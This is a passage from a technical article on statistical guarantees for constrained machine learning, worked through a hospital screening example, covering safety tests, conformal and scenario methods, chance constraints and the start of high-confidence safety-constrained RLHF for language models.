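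The exact binomial bound relies on the number of flags following a binomial distribution. The model passes if a true flag rate of 10% would produce the observed number of flags or fewer at most 5% of the time. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes this bound as the most precise for yes-or-no losses and recommends always using it for them. For graded losses, the paper recommends a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which gets tighter when the losses vary little.

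Student's t-test adds a multiple of the measured standard error to the measured average. For 1,250 patients the multiple is 1.646, almost the same as the normal quantile, and the measured rate must be at most about 8.7%. The test is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true here. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one. They defend the practice by noting that high-risk medical research uses the same tests, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions.

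For the hospital's cap, the approximation lowers confidence by less than one percentage point. The error can be much larger with rare events. In the earlier example, with a 1% limit on serious complications and only 100 records, the t-test has the same flaw as the calibrated constraint and passes a model just over the limit about 37% of the time. The exact binomial test can't pass any model on 100 records, because even a result with no complications is too likely to be luck. It requires at least 299 patients without a complication.

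### The cost in refusals

A model that meets the cap can still fail the test. With the exact binomial bound, its chance of passing depends on its true false-alarm rate as follows.

| True rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | 14% |
| 9.0% | 31% |
| 8.5% | 56% |
| 8.0% | 78% |
| 7.5% | 93% |

The hospital therefore needs a candidate well below the cap. If it trains the candidate to flag 8.6% of the healthy patients in $D_1$, the measured rate in $D_2$ is about equally likely to be higher or lower than that, and the procedure returns No Solution Found about half the time. To make this less likely, the general-purpose algorithm in the 2017 preprint doubles the width of the confidence interval when it selects the candidate. For the hospital, this lowers the target in $D_1$ to about 7.5%, and a candidate that doesn't overfit would then pass about 85% of the time.

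This makes the model less accurate. At the earlier rate of 25 extra errors per 10,000 patients for each percentage point the limit is tightened, a target of 7.5% adds about 62 errors, compared with 24 for the calibrated constraint. The hospital also trains on only half its records. Thomas and colleagues trained on even less in their 2017 regression algorithms, using 20% of the data to select the candidate and 80% to test it. With that split, the hospital would test on 2,000 healthy patients and could accept a measured rate of about 8.9%, but it would have only 500 left for training.

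The choice of bound can matter far more than the choice of split. In a simulation in the preprint, an algorithm had to predict job applicants' aptitude while keeping the gap in mean error between two groups small. With Hoeffding's inequality, it needed data on about 500,000 applicants before it returned a model more than half the time. With the t-test, it needed about 1,500, and it still returned an unacceptable model less than 5% of the time. The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the full range of possible prediction errors, which can in principle be much bigger than they usually are.

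### What a refusal means, and what a pass means

The guarantee counts No Solution Found as an acceptable outcome. This makes sense when the hospital can fall back on something, such as its old screening model. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work where a new decision has to be made. The fallback may also be no better than the rejected model. If the old model flags 12% of healthy patients, the hospital will keep exceeding its cap until a new model passes.

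Returning no model can also be correct when no model could meet all the requirements. In the job-applicant simulation, no model can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors, because the groups differ in aptitude. An algorithm required to achieve both should nearly always return No Solution Found, whereas ordinary training would return a model that breaks at least one requirement.

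The 95% is the probability that a run doesn't release a bad model, not the share of released models that are good, so even a procedure that never releases a model satisfies the guarantee. Suppose 900 of the thousand hospitals produce candidates with a true rate just over 10%, and the other 100 produce candidates with a true rate of 9%. About 42 of the bad candidates pass the exact test, and so do about 31 of the good ones. Only 4.2% of the hospitals release a bad model, which is within the promised 5%, but more than half of the 73 released models break the cap. A model that passes therefore deserves less confidence if it comes from a hospital with a poor training method than if it comes from one whose candidates nearly always pass.

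### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university. They required the mean prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points on a four-point scale, with about 95% probability.

Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. In the 2017 preprint, the gap between the errors for men and women was 0.27 or 0.28 points for all three. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm had a gap of 0.03 and a slightly higher prediction error. Thomas and colleagues also tried linear regression with a penalty on the gap. A weight of 0.1 only reduced the gap to 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. So a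 penalty can work if the user guesses the right weight, but even with a weight of 1, the result was too uncertain to support 95% confidence.

This experiment is better evidence about the size of the gap than about the confidence level. Thomas and colleagues measured the gap by training on all students but one, predicting the grade of the student left out, and repeating this for every student. Any two training sets differ by a single student, so the 43,303 runs are little more than one draw of the data.

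A second experiment in the *Science* paper comes closer to testing the probability itself. The task was to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials with varying amounts of data and compared their algorithms with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Each of those methods violated at least one definition. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five, with no significant loss of accuracy once they had enough data to return a model.

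### Adjusting insulin doses

The second application was choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who has to inject insulin before meals. The dose depends on the size of the meal, the patient's blood sugar and two personal settings that a doctor usually adjusts every few months. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much makes it dangerously low, which is the more serious error. Thomas and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would use daily records to improve the settings, with a 95% probability of not making low blood sugar more common.

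In the 2017 version, the doctor starts with a range for each setting, and each day the patient uses values drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm considers 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. To estimate how a narrower range would perform, the algorithm essentially averages performance over the days when the patient's settings fell inside that range. It also uses a rough model of the patient to reduce the noise in these estimates.

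The baseline used the same estimates but had no safety test, and returned the range with the best predicted outcome. Although its objective penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high, it often returned settings that increased low blood sugar when it had little data. Across 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned such settings, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

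The 200 trials produced no failures, which is strong evidence that the failure rate was under 5%, since a true rate above 1.5% would usually have produced at least one. But the 2017 study covered only one simulated adult, and the result depended partly on the rough model. Without that model, some trials returned harmful settings, though well under 5% did. The test also became less useful as data accumulated. With about 75 days of data, the baseline was already safe in roughly 95% of trials, but the tested algorithm didn't return new settings frequently until it had 100 to 150 days.

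### Trying several models on the same test

If the hospital's first candidate fails, adjusting the model and testing it again on the same patients voids the guarantee, because the choice of the new model then depends on $D_2$, which the proof does not allow. For example, if the hospital tests 20 models, all with true rates just over 10%, each has a 4.7% chance of passing by luck. If the models flag largely unrelated sets of patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. If they flag mostly the same patients, the chance is lower, but still above 4.7%.

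The insulin algorithm tested 27 candidates on the same data, so Thomas and colleagues divided the 5% among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's original settings. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. With this correction for 20 models, the hospital would have to test each at the 99.75% level and could accept at most 95 flags instead of 107.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method for adjusting a model after training. The developer lists possible values for a setting, such as the score above which the model flags a patient, and tests each value on held-out data. Each test produces a p-value, which is small when the results would be unlikely if the tested value broke the requirement. A multiple-testing rule then certifies a set of values that, with probability $1-\alpha$, all meet the requirement. The hospital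 can therefore pick whichever certified value finds the most sick patients, even if it uses the same held-out records to compare them.

Fixed sequence testing often allows a less strict limit than Bonferroni. The hospital decides on an order before looking at the held-out data, for example from the highest flagging threshold to the lowest. It tests each threshold at the full 95% level and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold that breaks the cap only if it certifies the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. So the hospital can test 20 or 200 thresholds and still accept up to 107 flags for each one.

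The order of the tests matters. Suppose the hospital also requires the model to find 80% of sick patients. The highest threshold flags almost nobody, so it fails this requirement, and a sequence that starts there stops without certifying anything. The hospital could use $D_1$ to guess which threshold satisfies both requirements by the widest margin, and start there. Alternatively, it could start five sequences at different thresholds and test each at the 99% level. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme, which gives each value a share of the 5% and, if the value passes, moves its share to related values.

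### Prediction sets, and guarantees that hold only on average

When the false-alarm cap is the only requirement, the thresholds have a natural order, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of flags. Bates and colleagues had already used this property for models that return a set of possible answers. In their example, a model returns a set of diagnoses that an MRI scan might support. The penalty is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal". A larger set can only lower the penalty, so the developer wants the smallest sets that keep the average penalty within a limit.

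The method computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss at each set size, then picks the smallest size at which this bound, and the bound at every larger size, is below the limit. It can fail only by picking a size smaller than the one at which the true average loss equals the limit. The bound at that size would then have to be too low, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, so this one comparison covers every possible size. Bates and colleagues call the results risk-controlling prediction sets. *Learn then Test* extends the approach to limits on quantities that can rise or fall as the threshold changes, such as the share of wrong labels among those a model assigns to an image.

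Both methods require only that the held-out data resemble the cases the model will face. The training data can come from a different source, so a hospital could buy a model and certify a threshold using data from its own patients.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. Like conformal prediction, it limits the expected loss only *on average over the draw of the held-out data*. For a loss between 0 and 1 that falls as the setting $t$ rises, it picks the smallest $t$ for which

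$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le r,$$

where $\hat R(t)$ is the average loss on the $n$ held-out cases and $r$ is the limit. The extra $1/(n+1)$ treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. With 1,250 healthy patients and a limit of 10%, the hospital could accept 124 flags, or 9.9%, compared with 107 under the exact binomial test.

If a thousand hospitals did this, their average false-alarm rate would be at most 10%, but about half of them would exceed 10%. That may be enough for a company that supplies all of them and cares about the total number of false alarms. A hospital that has to meet the cap itself needs one of the methods with a confidence level.

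### When to test, when to calibrate and when to do both

A calibrated constraint suits a simple model and a moderate amount of data. It uses every record for training, always returns a model, and lets the hospital train to about 9.05% instead of 7.5%. A safety test is better for a neural network, a model whose training the hospital can't control, or a requirement that is hard to optimise. It is also better when the hospital has to convince outsiders, who can check the test without understanding the training. But the hospital needs enough data to hold some back for the test, and a fallback if the model fails it.

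The hospital can also combine the two methods by training on $D_1$ with a calibrated constraint and then testing the result on $D_2$. The test now provides the 95% confidence, so the radius of the divergence ball instead controls how often the model fails the test. For a 90% chance of passing, the hospital would train with a margin of about 3.7 standard errors, or a measured rate of about 7.3% in $D_1$. If memorisation then lowers the measured rate by one point, the chance of passing drops to roughly 60%, but the chance of releasing a bad model stays at 5% or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines a deliberately pessimistic training constraint with a final t-test in this way for language models.

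After a model passes, the hospital may want to retrain it on all 2,500 healthy patients to recover the accuracy lost by splitting the data. The retrained model would probably be better, but it would be a different model, and the hospital would have no unused patient data left to test it on.

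## Limiting the share of individual cases that violate

The hospital's limit on serious harm, unlike its false-alarm cap, concerns individual patients: at most 1% of them may suffer harm above 1 from follow-up tests. Write $c(\theta; Z)$ for a patient's harm minus 1, so that a positive value breaks the rule. The hospital wants 95% confidence that

$$\mathbb{P}_Z\{c(\hat\theta_n; Z) > 0\} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

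A developer can test a finished model on patients it wasn't trained on, which works for a model of any size, or build the limit on the share of violations into training, which gets much harder as the model grows.

### Zero violations in 299 patients

As noted earlier, the exact binomial test can certify a 1% limit with 299 fresh patients if none of them breaks the rule. The reason is that a model with a true share over 1% would have a chance of less than $0.99^{299}$, or 4.95%, of such a clean run. For other levels, the number of clean cases the hospital needs is

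$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which at 95% confidence is about $3/\varepsilon$. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 patients. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the 1% limit takes only 459.

This certificate requires the fewest patients, but good models often fail to earn it. A model that harms 0.5% of patients, half the permitted share, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 patients without a violation. If the hospital tests more patients, it can allow a few violations and still have 95% confidence, as long as it fixes the number of patients and the number of allowed violations in advance.

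| Violations allowed | Patients needed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% share passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 6 | 1,182 | 62% |
| 9 | 1,568 | 74% |

### Setting a threshold by rank

The same arithmetic can be used to choose a threshold as well as to check one. *Neyman-Pearson Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics* (2018) applies it to classifiers in which one type of error matters more than the other. Tong, Feng and Li call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any technique that gives each case a score, including logistic regression and neural networks.

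For the hospital's 10% cap on false alarms, the algorithm has three steps.

1. Train a scoring model on the sick patients and half of the healthy ones.
2. Score the other 1,250 healthy patients and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. Take the 108th highest score as the threshold, and flag anyone who scores above it.

The rank comes from the binomial distribution. Let $q$ be the score that exactly 10% of healthy people in the population exceed. The hospital doesn't know $q$, but its threshold breaks the cap only if it is below $q$, which happens only if at most 107 of the 1,250 patients score above $q$. Each patient scores above $q$ with probability 10%, so the chance that at most 107 do is 4.7%, for any model and any distribution of scores. The limit of 107 flags is the same as in the exact binomial test, but the hospital no longer has to list candidate thresholds or choose an order for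 testing them.

For a 10% cap at 95% confidence, the method needs at least 29 healthy patients, and with exactly 29 the threshold has to be their highest score. The group of 40 healthy patients mentioned earlier is still too small to allow a lower threshold, so a hospital using that group could flag a new patient only if the patient scored higher than all 40.

Ranking also helps when the hospital hasn't set a limit for harm. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of future patients will suffer more harm than the worst-affected of 299 fresh patients.

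### Enforcing the rule on every training case

The scenario approach, from control engineering, applies the rule during training by minimising the loss subject to $c(\theta; Z_i) \le 0$ for each of $N$ sampled cases, or "scenarios". The trained model then has no violations on these cases, but they aren't fresh, since training chose the model to satisfy them.

When the loss and the condition are convex in $\theta$, the number of parameters $d$ limits how much this matters. At most $d$ of the samples determine the solution, in the way that two lines fix a corner in a plane, and one could delete the others without changing the model. Those other samples are therefore almost as good as fresh ones. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, turned this into a bound:

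$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{data}}\Big\{\mathbb{P}_Z\{c(\hat\theta_N; Z) > 0\} > \varepsilon\Big\} \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability of seeing fewer than $d$ violations among $N$ fresh cases when the true share is exactly $\varepsilon$. With one parameter, this probability is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the hospital again needs 299 patients. With ten parameters, the hospital needs 1,568, the same number as for a test that allows nine violations. Each extra parameter raises the required number of patients as much as allowing one more violation would. For some convex problems the bound holds with equality, so no formula that uses only $N$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$ can give a tighter bound.

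A model with a million parameters would need about 100.2 million patients, or roughly 100 per parameter. The hospital's 2,500 healthy patients are enough for a model with at most 17 parameters. When a network has more parameters than training cases, as large networks often do, the sum covers every possible count and equals 1, so the bound gives no information. Such a network may still rarely break the rule, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which training uses every parameter to accommodate a different patient, and this may not happen in real training. The theorem also assumes convexity, so it wouldn't cover a neural network even with enough data.

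Later versions count only the samples that determine the solution, which may be far fewer than $d$. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is hard to use for non-convex problems, because a tight guarantee requires finding a small set of samples that gives the same solution as the full set, which means solving the problem repeatedly on different subsets. For a large network, each solve would be a full training run.

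### Neural certificates

One way around the parameter count is to apply the scenario approach to only a small part of a network. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) does this for certificates, functions that prove something about a controlled system, such as a robot subject to random disturbances. The paper's certificate $V$ assigns a number to every state of the system. It must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 wherever the system can start, and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state. Outside the goal and the unsafe region, it must also fall on average as the system moves. If these conditions hold, the system reaches its goal before entering an unsafe state with probability at least $1-1/\beta$, so $\beta = 20$ guarantees at least 95%.

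Their first method divides the state space into cells and computes bounds on $V$ over each cell, which proves the conditions for every state. It handles systems with up to about five dimensions, beyond which there are too many cells. The second method samples states and trains only the last layer of the network. The output and all the conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so the problem is a linear program, which is convex, and $d$ is now the number of weights in one layer. A layer with 100 weights would need about 11,700 samples for $\varepsilon$ = 1% at 95% confidence, or about 1.2 million for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%. A computer can generate the samples because the equations of the system are known. The method worked for systems with at least ten dimensions.

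A proof that the system is safe needs the certificate's conditions to hold in *every* state. If they may fail in 0.01% of states, the system could enter one of those states, and the proof no longer holds. The 0.01% is also measured over the distribution from which the engineer sampled states, which may differ from how often the system visits them. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), distinguishes such statistical guarantees from those based on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change between sampled points. Such a limit can extend a guarantee to the states between samples, but covering a ten-dimensional space with ten points per dimension takes ten billion samples.

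The hospital has no equations for its patients, so it can't simulate more cases. It could still freeze most of a network and retrain a last layer of up to 17 weights under the rule, if the condition is convex in those weights and the frozen part was trained on other data.

### Replacing the count with an average

The scenario approach also fails if no model can satisfy the rule for every patient on file, or if one unusual patient makes the model much worse for everyone else. A chance constraint permits some violations, but counting them gives training no useful gradient. Nemirovski and Shapiro's solution, mentioned earlier, is to replace the count with a convex function that is never smaller. For any $t > 0$,

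$$\mathbf{1}\{c > 0\} \le \max\Big(0,\ 1 + \frac{c}{t}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{1}\{c > 0\} \le e^{c/t}.$$

The first function is the hinge from the section on surrogates, with a width $t$ that training can adjust. Requiring its average to be at most $\varepsilon$ for the best $t$ gives a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\min_{t>0}\ \Big\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ c(\theta;Z) + t)\big] - t\Big\} \le 0.$$

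The CVaR constraint requires the average of $c$ over the worst 1% of patients to be at most zero, so their average harm must be at most 1. The chance constraint only requires the 99th percentile of harm to be at most 1. Alcántara and Ruiz (2022), in *On data-driven chance constraint learning for mixed-integer optimization problems*, note that the CVaR version is more conservative but easier to put into an optimisation problem, because it has a linear formulation.

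Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR takes account of how bad the violations are. Suppose 0.5% of patients suffer harm of 3, and the next worst 0.5% suffer harm of 0.2. The chance constraint holds because only 0.5% of patients are above the limit and it permits 1%. But the average harm over the worst 1% is 1.6, which is above the limit, so the CVaR constraint fails. A hospital that considers harm of 3 much worse than harm of 1.1 may prefer the CVaR constraint.

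The exponential function gives a stricter constraint than the hinge, since no convex function of this kind gives a looser one than the hinge when $t$ is free. The table shows how far below the limit the mean must be for normally distributed harm, and what share of patients then actually exceed the limit.

| Constraint for a 1% limit | Distance in standard deviations | Actual share of violations |
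|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 2.33 | 1.00% |
| CVaR | 2.67 | 0.38% |
| Exponential bound | 3.03 | 0.12% |

The exponential bound is mainly useful when $c$ is a sum of many independent parts, such as the losses on separate investments. The average of the exponential is then a product of simple averages, which one can often calculate without sampling.

A model trained on either substitute still needs a margin or a test on fresh data, because training uses only sample averages. With 2,500 patients, the worst 1% is 25 people, so the sampling error is large. The hinge version is an expected-value constraint with one extra parameter, $t$, so the hospital could in principle calibrate it by the reweighting method, but the normal approximation would be poor with so few patients in the tail.

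### Permitting some violations in the sample

*A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (Luedtke and Ahmed, 2008) keeps the count of violations and lets a chosen fraction of the samples violate the condition. If this fraction is below $\varepsilon$, a large enough sample makes the solution satisfy the true chance constraint with high probability. Setting the fraction above $\varepsilon$ instead gives, with high probability, a lower bound on the loss of any solution that satisfies the true constraint. A developer can use this bound to judge how much accuracy a cautious solution gives up.

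To choose among a million models with $\varepsilon$ = 1% and 95% confidence, the hospital needs 1,673 patients if it permits no violations in the sample. If it permits violations in 0.5% of the sample, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 336,000 patients, because the hospital must now distinguish a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 1% for every model at once. A sharper bound for rare events reduces this to about 10,900. Permitting violations still requires several times as much data, but it prevents a few unusual patients from determining which model is chosen.

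It also makes the optimisation harder. Alcántara and Ruiz point out that the usual formulation adds a yes-or-no variable for each sample to record whether the solution may violate the requirement there. With 2,500 patients, the solver has to choose up to 12 to exempt from the requirement, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Exact solvers can do this for some linear problems, but not for training a neural network.

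### Optimise first, then calibrate

Zhao and colleagues combine sample approximation with a second data set. The first step of their method, conformal predictive programming, finds the lowest-cost solution for which a high percentile of $c$ in the sample is at most zero, which permits a few violations. Because the solution depends on these same samples, the usual conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

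The second step therefore evaluates the chosen solution on $L$ new cases and sets $C$ to a high percentile of the results. If $C \le 0$, the solution passes. If $C$ is 0.08, the hospital could meet the rule with a harm limit of 1.08 instead of 1, which is more informative than No Solution Found. As in the safety test, the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on convexity.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which percentile the user chooses. Zhao and colleagues offer a marginal version, which holds on average over calibration sets, and a conditional version, which is the nested form with confidence $1-\alpha$. With 299 calibration patients and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the marginal version sets $C$ to the third-highest value, so a model passes with up to two violations. A model whose true violation share is just over 1% would pass in 42% of calibration sets under the marginal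 version and in 5% under the zero-violation test. A pass under the marginal version is therefore weak evidence that the model meets the rule.

The conditional version they present has the opposite problem, because the Hoeffding-type margin it adds to the percentile, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2L)}$, is far too large for rare events. At $\varepsilon$ = 1% and 95% confidence, it can't certify anything with fewer than about 15,200 calibration cases, while the exact binomial calculation needs only 299. Zhao and colleagues mention that other versions of the conditional bound are sometimes less strict, and that earlier work used the exact binomial bound for the same purpose.

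### When the condition is itself a prediction

So far, the hospital could observe whether a case broke the rule. But engineers often have to choose a design before they can observe how it performs. In constraint learning, they train a model $\hat h(x)$ on past data to predict the outcome of a design $x$, then look for the cheapest design whose *predicted* outcome is acceptable.

The cheapest design usually has a predicted outcome exactly at the limit. Alcántara and Ruiz observe that if prediction errors are normal and centred on zero, the true outcome violates the limit half the time, much like a model trained under a binding cap. They suggest predicting a percentile instead of the mean. A model can learn the 99th percentile by training on a loss that penalises underprediction 99 times as heavily as overprediction. The resulting design is more cautious, but its reliability depends on how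 accurately the model has learned the percentile.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, aim for a formal guarantee. They train a second model $\hat u(x)$ to predict the size of the error in the prediction $\hat h(x)$. They then use separate calibration data to set a multiplier $\hat q$ so that the interval $\hat h(x) \pm \hat q\,\hat u(x)$ contains the outcome for a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The optimiser may choose only designs whose whole interval is acceptable. According to their theorem, any design it chooses is truly acceptable with probability at least 90%.

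The theorem assumes that optimisation does not favour designs whose intervals miss the true outcome. Specifically, among truly acceptable designs, the interval must contain the true outcome as often for designs that pass the interval check as for those that fail it, and the same must hold among unacceptable designs.

A design passes only if its whole interval is acceptable, so if a passing design's true outcome is unacceptable, the interval can't contain it. Coverage for such designs is therefore zero, but the second half of this assumption requires at least 90%. The assumption can hold only if no unacceptable design ever passes, which is stronger than the conclusion the theorem is supposed to establish.

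Most designs that pass a check can be unacceptable even when the intervals used in the check have 90% coverage. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible designs are acceptable, and the intervals contain the true outcome for exactly 90% of the acceptable designs and 90% of the unacceptable ones. Then 99 unacceptable designs have intervals that miss the true outcome. If about half of those intervals lie entirely in the acceptable range, about 50 unacceptable designs pass the check, along with at most 10 acceptable ones. More than 80% of the designs available to the optimiser are then unacceptable. If unacceptable designs also tend to be cheaper, the optimiser will favour them.

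Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the optimiser concentrates on regions where calibration data are sparse, and call it a theoretical compromise. To support the assumption, they measured coverage on 1,000 test cases, where the 90% intervals contained the outcome for 95.4% of acceptable cases and 89.3% of unacceptable ones. But the test cases were drawn at random, like the 1,000 designs in the example, so these results don't show how often the intervals contain the outcome for designs that an optimiser picks.

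Ovalle and colleagues' optimisation results are more relevant. In one task, they designed a chemical reactor at the lowest cost while keeping its output above a minimum, using 100 random sets of prices and four types of prediction model. With their method, at least 90% of the chosen designs met the true requirement for every type of model. Ordinary constraint learning fell short of that target with every type. An older approach, which trains up to 50 models and requires most of them to predict that a design meets the requirement, came close only with neural networks and took about a hundred times as long. The new method's designs cost about 7% more. In a second task, choosing cheap food baskets that people would find palatable, the new method was again the only one to reach the target.

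So the method can work well in practice, at least when the prediction model is accurate near the chosen designs. The evidence covers two tasks, and all 100 problems in each used the same calibration data, so it doesn't show how much a different calibration set would change the results. An engineer who expects to solve many similar problems could get a guarantee without the assumption by building or simulating the designs chosen for 29 randomly selected problems. If all 29 meet the requirement, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 10% of future designs from the same procedure will fail, as long as future problems resemble those 29.

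### Requiring the condition for every case

In some applications, any share of violations seems too high. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) set $\varepsilon$ to zero and require the condition to hold with probability one. For example, a classifier might have to give nearly the same prediction when any image is rotated slightly, or keep its loss below a limit on every case. As in the scenario approach, training enforces the condition on every sample.

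Finite data can't confirm that a model never violates a condition, and Boero and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their guarantee is that the violation share gets close to zero as the data grow, and that the model's loss approaches that of the best model with no violations at all. The second part turns out to be the harder one. They show this with a problem that has a single parameter:

$$\min_\theta\ (\theta-1)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta \le x \ \text{ for every possible } x \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

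Since $x$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the solution is $\theta$ = 0, with a loss of 1. A developer with $N$ samples would instead set $\theta$ to the smallest sampled $x$. If $x$ is uniformly distributed and $N$ is 2,500, the smallest sample is below 0.0012 with 95% probability, and the loss is close to 1. But if small values are so rare that the probability of a value below $x$ falls like $e^{-1/x}$, the 95% bound is about 0.15, where the loss is 0.72. With 100,000 times as many samples, the bound is still about 0.055. If small values are rarer still, the smallest sample can approach zero arbitrarily slowly as $N$ grows.

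The violation share is easy to bound here. With 2,500 samples, the scenario formula with $d$ = 1 gives a bound of 0.12% with 95% confidence under either distribution. A developer who can accept a tiny share of violations therefore has a much easier problem than one who needs to know what it would take to have none.

Boero and colleagues trace the difficulty to the Lagrange multipliers. Their method gives each case its own multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable loss depends on the condition at that case, relative to how likely the case is to be sampled. In the example, only the condition at $x$ = 0 affects the best achievable loss, and the probability of sampling $x$ = 0 is zero, so its multiplier is infinite. If no multiplier exceeds $\gamma$, the error in the optimal value of the multiplier problem is at most a term that is proportional to $\gamma$ and shrinks with more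 data.

When the multipliers might be too large, the developer can clip them, resetting any that exceeds $\gamma$ to $\gamma$. Boero and colleagues prove that clipping is equivalent to letting each case exceed its limit at a price of $\gamma$ per unit. For a limit of zero, the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ c(\theta; Z))\big].$$

This penalizes the average excess, so the requirement for every case becomes a trade-off. The penalty tends to concentrate violations in a few cases, but the developer doesn't choose how many. A small $\gamma$ makes the result a more reliable estimate of the relaxed problem but allows more and larger violations of the original condition.

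For neural networks, the theory also leaves an error in the loss that depends on the network's flexibility and doesn't shrink with more data. The bound on the violation share comes from uniform convergence over all possible models, so it may be too loose to use for a large network. When training works through the multipliers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one solution of the final problem has the stated properties, and training may find a different one.

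To test whether the approach helps in practice, Boero and colleagues trained models to predict whether a workflow of several language-model agents sharing a job would solve a given programming problem. The problems came from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. The researchers compared ordinary training with two versions that limited the loss on every example, one of which clipped the multipliers at 1, and ran each method with 10 random seeds.

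As the theory predicts, the rarer HumanEval examples received larger multipliers. Compared with ordinary training, the clipped version cut the average test loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and raised accuracy by 10.0%. On MBPP the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, because most of the increase came from examples that the model still classified correctly, but with less certainty.

The unclipped version kept the loss below 1.5 on nearly all test examples. A loss of 1.5 means the model gave the right answer a probability of 22%, so an example can stay below this limit and still be misclassified. The constraint mainly removed confident mistakes. To estimate the share of cases that still exceed the limit, a developer would have to count violations on fresh examples.

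## Applying the guarantees to language models

Suppose the hospital adds a language-model chatbot to answer patients' questions and wants at most 1% of its answers to be harmful. The earlier methods still apply in principle, since each answer is either harmful or not. But a language model usually picks its words at random from a distribution, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another. The hospital therefore has to decide whether the 1% limit applies to all the chatbot's answers together or to the repeated answers to each question separately. It also needs a way to identify harmful answers, and most methods use a second trained model for this.

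A chatbot can meet almost any limit on harm by refusing to answer. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, rely on this when they assume that some model satisfies their safety constraint by some margin. They train a model for helpfulness and then for safety, and prove bounds on how far it can exceed the limit, but the user doesn't choose a confidence level. The following methods let the user set a probability or a share.

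| Method | When it acts | What it limits | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence RLHF | In training, with a test before release | Average score from a model that rates harm | Prompts and answers |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | In later training for a new task | Share of stored safe answers that become less likely | Nothing, since the list of answers is fixed |
| Chance-constrained inference | When a user asks a question | Share of invalid answers to that question | Repeated answers to one question |

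### High-confidence training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to make language models more useful. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Further training adjusts the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) adds a cost model that learns from people's judgements of which answer is more harmful. Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit.

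Safe RLHF gives no confidence level for that limit. Chittepu and colleagues add one by applying the Seldonian procedure. If $C(x,y)$ is the cost model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tau$ is the limit, they require

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{data}}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[C(x,y)] \le \tau\big\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where No Solution Found counts as meeting the limit. After training, the model answers each held-out prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test decides whether to release the model.

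To make a pass likely, training uses a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus $K$ standard deviations must be at most $\tau$, with

$$K = 4\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

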